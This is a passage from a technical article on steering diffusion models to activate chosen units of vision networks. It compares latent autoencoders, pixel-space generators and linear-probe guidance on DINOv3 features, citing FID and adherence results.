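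A diffusion model can lack fine detail even without an autoencoder. DeCo doesn't use one, and its α is higher than SANA's. Lin and colleagues largely restored the missing detail by training DeCo further with an adversarial loss, in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. This lowered α to 2.24 and improved FID from 33.3 to 28.6.

The same approach failed on the latent generators. In one test, the second network evaluated PixArt's decoded pictures, so its gradient passed through the decoder, as it does in guidance. FID rose slightly, from 33.7 to 34.3, and recall, which measures variety, fell from 0.43 to 0.19. This experiment changed the generator's weights instead of guiding individual samples, and poorly chosen settings could have contributed to the result. It still suggests that a gradient passed through a decoder works poorly for adding fine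 detail.

Details can also be rare in generated pictures because of the kinds of pictures a generator tends to produce. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pictures from 13 generators and tested them on real photographs. Pictures from newer generators matched their prompts better but were generally worse training data. The researchers attribute this to a narrow range of attractive pictures with poor texture. Such a generator may rarely produce a scratched or dusty surface, even if its decoder can render one.

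### What observer networks notice

Observer networks respond to the changes made by encoding and decoding an image. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) passed photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and compared DINOv3's summary vector, the class token, before and after. The copies look identical to the originals, but a small classifier trained on such pairs recognised 98 percent of the copies from the class tokens in layers 8 to 18, and only 50 percent from the final layer's class token.

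The autoencoder does more to a picture than blur it. Pandey measured how far the class token of layer 16 moves when a picture goes through a further round trip. It moves very little if the picture has already been through the autoencoder. This measure separated copies from originals with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Photographs blurred to the same pixel error scored 0.31, so blurring did not make them look like copies by this measure.

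Some of the change comes from the decoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 share an encoder but have different decoders. On one benchmark, a test using the original decoder attributed 99 percent of the pictures from version 1.4 to that decoder, while a test using the newer decoder attributed 26 percent of them to the newer one. Each decoder evidently produces its own range of pictures, and a unit in a middle layer of DINOv3 might respond to such differences.

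Pandey's results suggest that units in middle layers are at greater risk than units near the output. Consistent with this, Shirahama and colleagues generated guided pictures whose CLIP output vectors matched those of photographs with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Most of what CLIP's output describes can therefore pass through the decoder, although a single unit's activation could still be far off.

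There appear to be no published measurements of named neurons or SAE features before and after a round trip. Pandey's class tokens combine about a thousand numbers, and the distance between two of them doesn't show which units changed. For a user with a particular unit in mind, the missing measurement would be easy to make:

1. Record the unit's activation on photographs that activate it strongly, and again after a round trip. If the activation hardly changes, the autoencoder isn't the obstacle.
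2. If it drops, search for a latent image that gives the original activation when decoded, keeping its values in the normal range. If the search succeeds, the decoder can draw a suitable pattern and the encoder lost it. If it fails, the decoder is probably the limit, although the search itself may have been too weak.
3. If such a latent image exists but guided sampling never reaches the activation, rarity is the likely cause.

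The search in step 2 can exploit the observer network, so someone has to check that the picture it finds contains the original pattern.

### Whether the lost patterns are only noise

But losing these patterns could be useful. Vision networks respond to adversarial noise, which is faint noise that changes their output but means nothing to people. Such noise is one reason activation maximisation produces unreadable pictures. If the decoder couldn't draw it, guidance would have to raise the activation through visible changes.

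Autoencoders can remove such noise. In *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024), a VAE with limited capacity removed much of the faint pattern that had been added to images to stop networks from learning from them. When their pixel accuracy was similar, VAEs removed more of two kinds of pattern than ordinary autoencoders did. *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses pre-trained image generators as a similar filter to protect classifiers.

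These studies filter noise added to a picture in advance, whereas guidance searches for patterns that can pass through the decoder. Compression alone doesn't stop it from finding misleading ones. In the ScoreDial tests, MPGD-flow reached its targets for tyres without raising the auditor's score, and the latent images that Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimised could still collapse into high-frequency noise.

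Some of the lost detail helps identify what a picture shows. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs that had been encoded and decoded, then tested them on untouched ones. Accuracy fell only from 73.0 to about 70 percent on ordinary pictures, but from 51.6 to about 37.5 percent when the pictures contained only their high frequencies. Fine detail alone was therefore enough to recognise about half of the photographs, and encoding and decoding lost or altered part of that information.

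Ordinary photographs can help show whether a pattern lost in the round trip through the encoder and decoder is adversarial noise. If a unit is strongly active on the photographs and much less active after the round trip, the lost pattern can't be adversarial noise, because nobody optimised the photographs to activate the unit. The pattern might be fabric weave or skin pores, or something less useful, such as camera noise or compression artefacts. If the unit reaches a certain activation only on optimised pictures, a user who wants a natural result loses little when the decoder can't reproduce them.

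### Generating pixels directly

A generator that works directly on pixels avoids the encoder's losses and the decoder's limits, but a 1,024-pixel square colour picture has more than three million values. In an ordinary transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of patches. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (Crowson, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) reduced this by using full attention only on coarse versions of the picture and attention between neighbours at finer levels. Computation then grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and the model could generate faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

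Pixel generators have since become much more efficient. *PixelU* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a small transformer to predict the clean picture instead of the velocity, which contains noise, improves its FID from 190 to 44. The full model adds U-Net-style shortcuts and a coarser grid in the middle layers. It reached an FID of 1.63 on ImageNet at 256 pixels, compared with 1.82 for the larger JiT-G, and needed about a third of the computation. At 512 pixels, its FID was 1.92.

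These numbers are as good as those of strong latent generators, such as the 2.27 of Peebles and Xie's largest model at 256 pixels. PixelU takes a class label instead of a prompt, but DeCo accepts prompts and makes 512-pixel pictures. The ImageNet generator used in EnergyDPS makes small pictures and doesn't accept prompts, so a model like DeCo could overcome both limits.

Working on pixels removes only the obstacles that the autoencoder creates. Rarity is still an obstacle, as DeCo's lack of fine detail shows, and the gradient can now produce adversarial noise as easily as useful texture. Pixel generators are the better choice for units that respond to fine natural patterns, but their results need an independent check at least as much as those from latent generators.

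### Generating recognition features

Another option is to change what the latent image contains. Stable Diffusion's latent images store appearance in a form that makes the content hard to identify. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet using either the latent images of Stable Diffusion 2.1 or the features of recognition networks. Accuracy was high with features from DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and CLIP, and very low with the latent images. The latent images still contain the content, since the decoder can draw it, but a linear classifier can't identify it from weighted sums of the latent values.

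*Exploring Representation-Aligned Latent Space for Better Generation* (2025) trains a VAE so that its latent images also align with the features of a recognition network. Pictures of the same category then lie closer together in the latent space. A representation autoencoder goes further by using a frozen recognition network as the encoder and training only the decoder, which turns the features back into a picture. The diffusion model then generates the features themselves.

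*Linear Probes Can Guide* (Wang, Morano and colleagues, November 2026) used this design for control. Its method, LiSM, uses linear probes to guide a generator that produces DINOv3 features. A probe is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, fitted to predict a property such as an object's class. LiSM can apply the probe to the clean estimate at every step without decoding a picture.

A linear probe also avoids the error that early estimates cause in ordinary guidance. Suppose a noisy sample is equally likely to have come from either of two clean feature vectors, and the probe's output is 0 for one and 4 for the other. An ideal denoiser predicts the average of the two vectors, for which the probe outputs 2, the average of its two possible outputs. A probe fitted to clean pictures therefore remains valid at every noise level, to the extent that the denoiser is accurate.

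The best version of LiSM, called Fit-Path, works as follows at each step:

1. It runs the denoiser and applies the probe to the clean estimate.
2. It compares the result with the request, taking the remaining uncertainty into account, and computes a direction that would bring the features closer to the request.
3. It moves the noisy sample along this direction and runs the denoiser again.
4. It uses the difference between the two clean estimates as the correction.

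This requires no backpropagation. The second run also addresses a problem that Wang and colleagues call probe hacking, in which the probe's output changes but the decoded picture doesn't. A probe depends on only a few directions in the features, so moving along those directions alone may leave out the other changes that normally go with the property. The denoiser's response supplies some of them.

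Wang and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of request: an object's class, attributes of the whole picture, the area an object covers and the positions of its parts. They evaluated the decoded pictures with networks that were not used for guidance. Adherence combines the success rates on the four kinds of request, and preservation measures whether the pictures stayed realistic or kept the right class.

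| Method | Adherence | Preservation | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that guides through decoded pictures | 38.8 | 55.5 | 16.5 |
| Classifier trained on noisy features | 72.1 | 78.0 | 5.0 |
| Fit-Path | 87.2 | 72.8 | 8.5 |

The large gain over guidance through decoded pictures is good evidence that a readable latent space makes control easier. Probe hacking remains a serious risk for simpler versions. One of them only moved the features along the probe's direction, and on the two position tasks, its success rate was 72.2 percentage points higher when measured by the probe than when measured in the pictures. For Fit-Path, this gap averaged 4.7 points over all four tasks.

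The method would suit many of these units. A neuron or direction in the layer that the generator produces is already a linear probe, so no labelled pictures are needed to train it. An SAE feature's raw score is also linear, but its activation after TopK is not. A unit in an earlier layer generally isn't a linear function of the generated features, so controlling it would still require decoding.

Recognition features also lose image detail. In *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026), autoencoders built on DINOv2 reconstructed photographs visibly worse than Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The best reconstructions came from an autoencoder built on MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, the requested class appeared in only 47.5 percent of pictures generated with MAE features, compared with 89.0 percent with DINOv3 features. The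 features that preserve the most detail are therefore not necessarily the easiest to control, and a pixel generator may still work better for a unit that responds to fine texture.

Wang and colleagues request that a probe's output be above or below a threshold. They could in principle request a specific value by using two thresholds close together, but they did not test this. A user who tried it would have to run DINOv3 on the decoded picture and measure the activation again, because the generated features can have the requested value even when the features computed from the picture don't.
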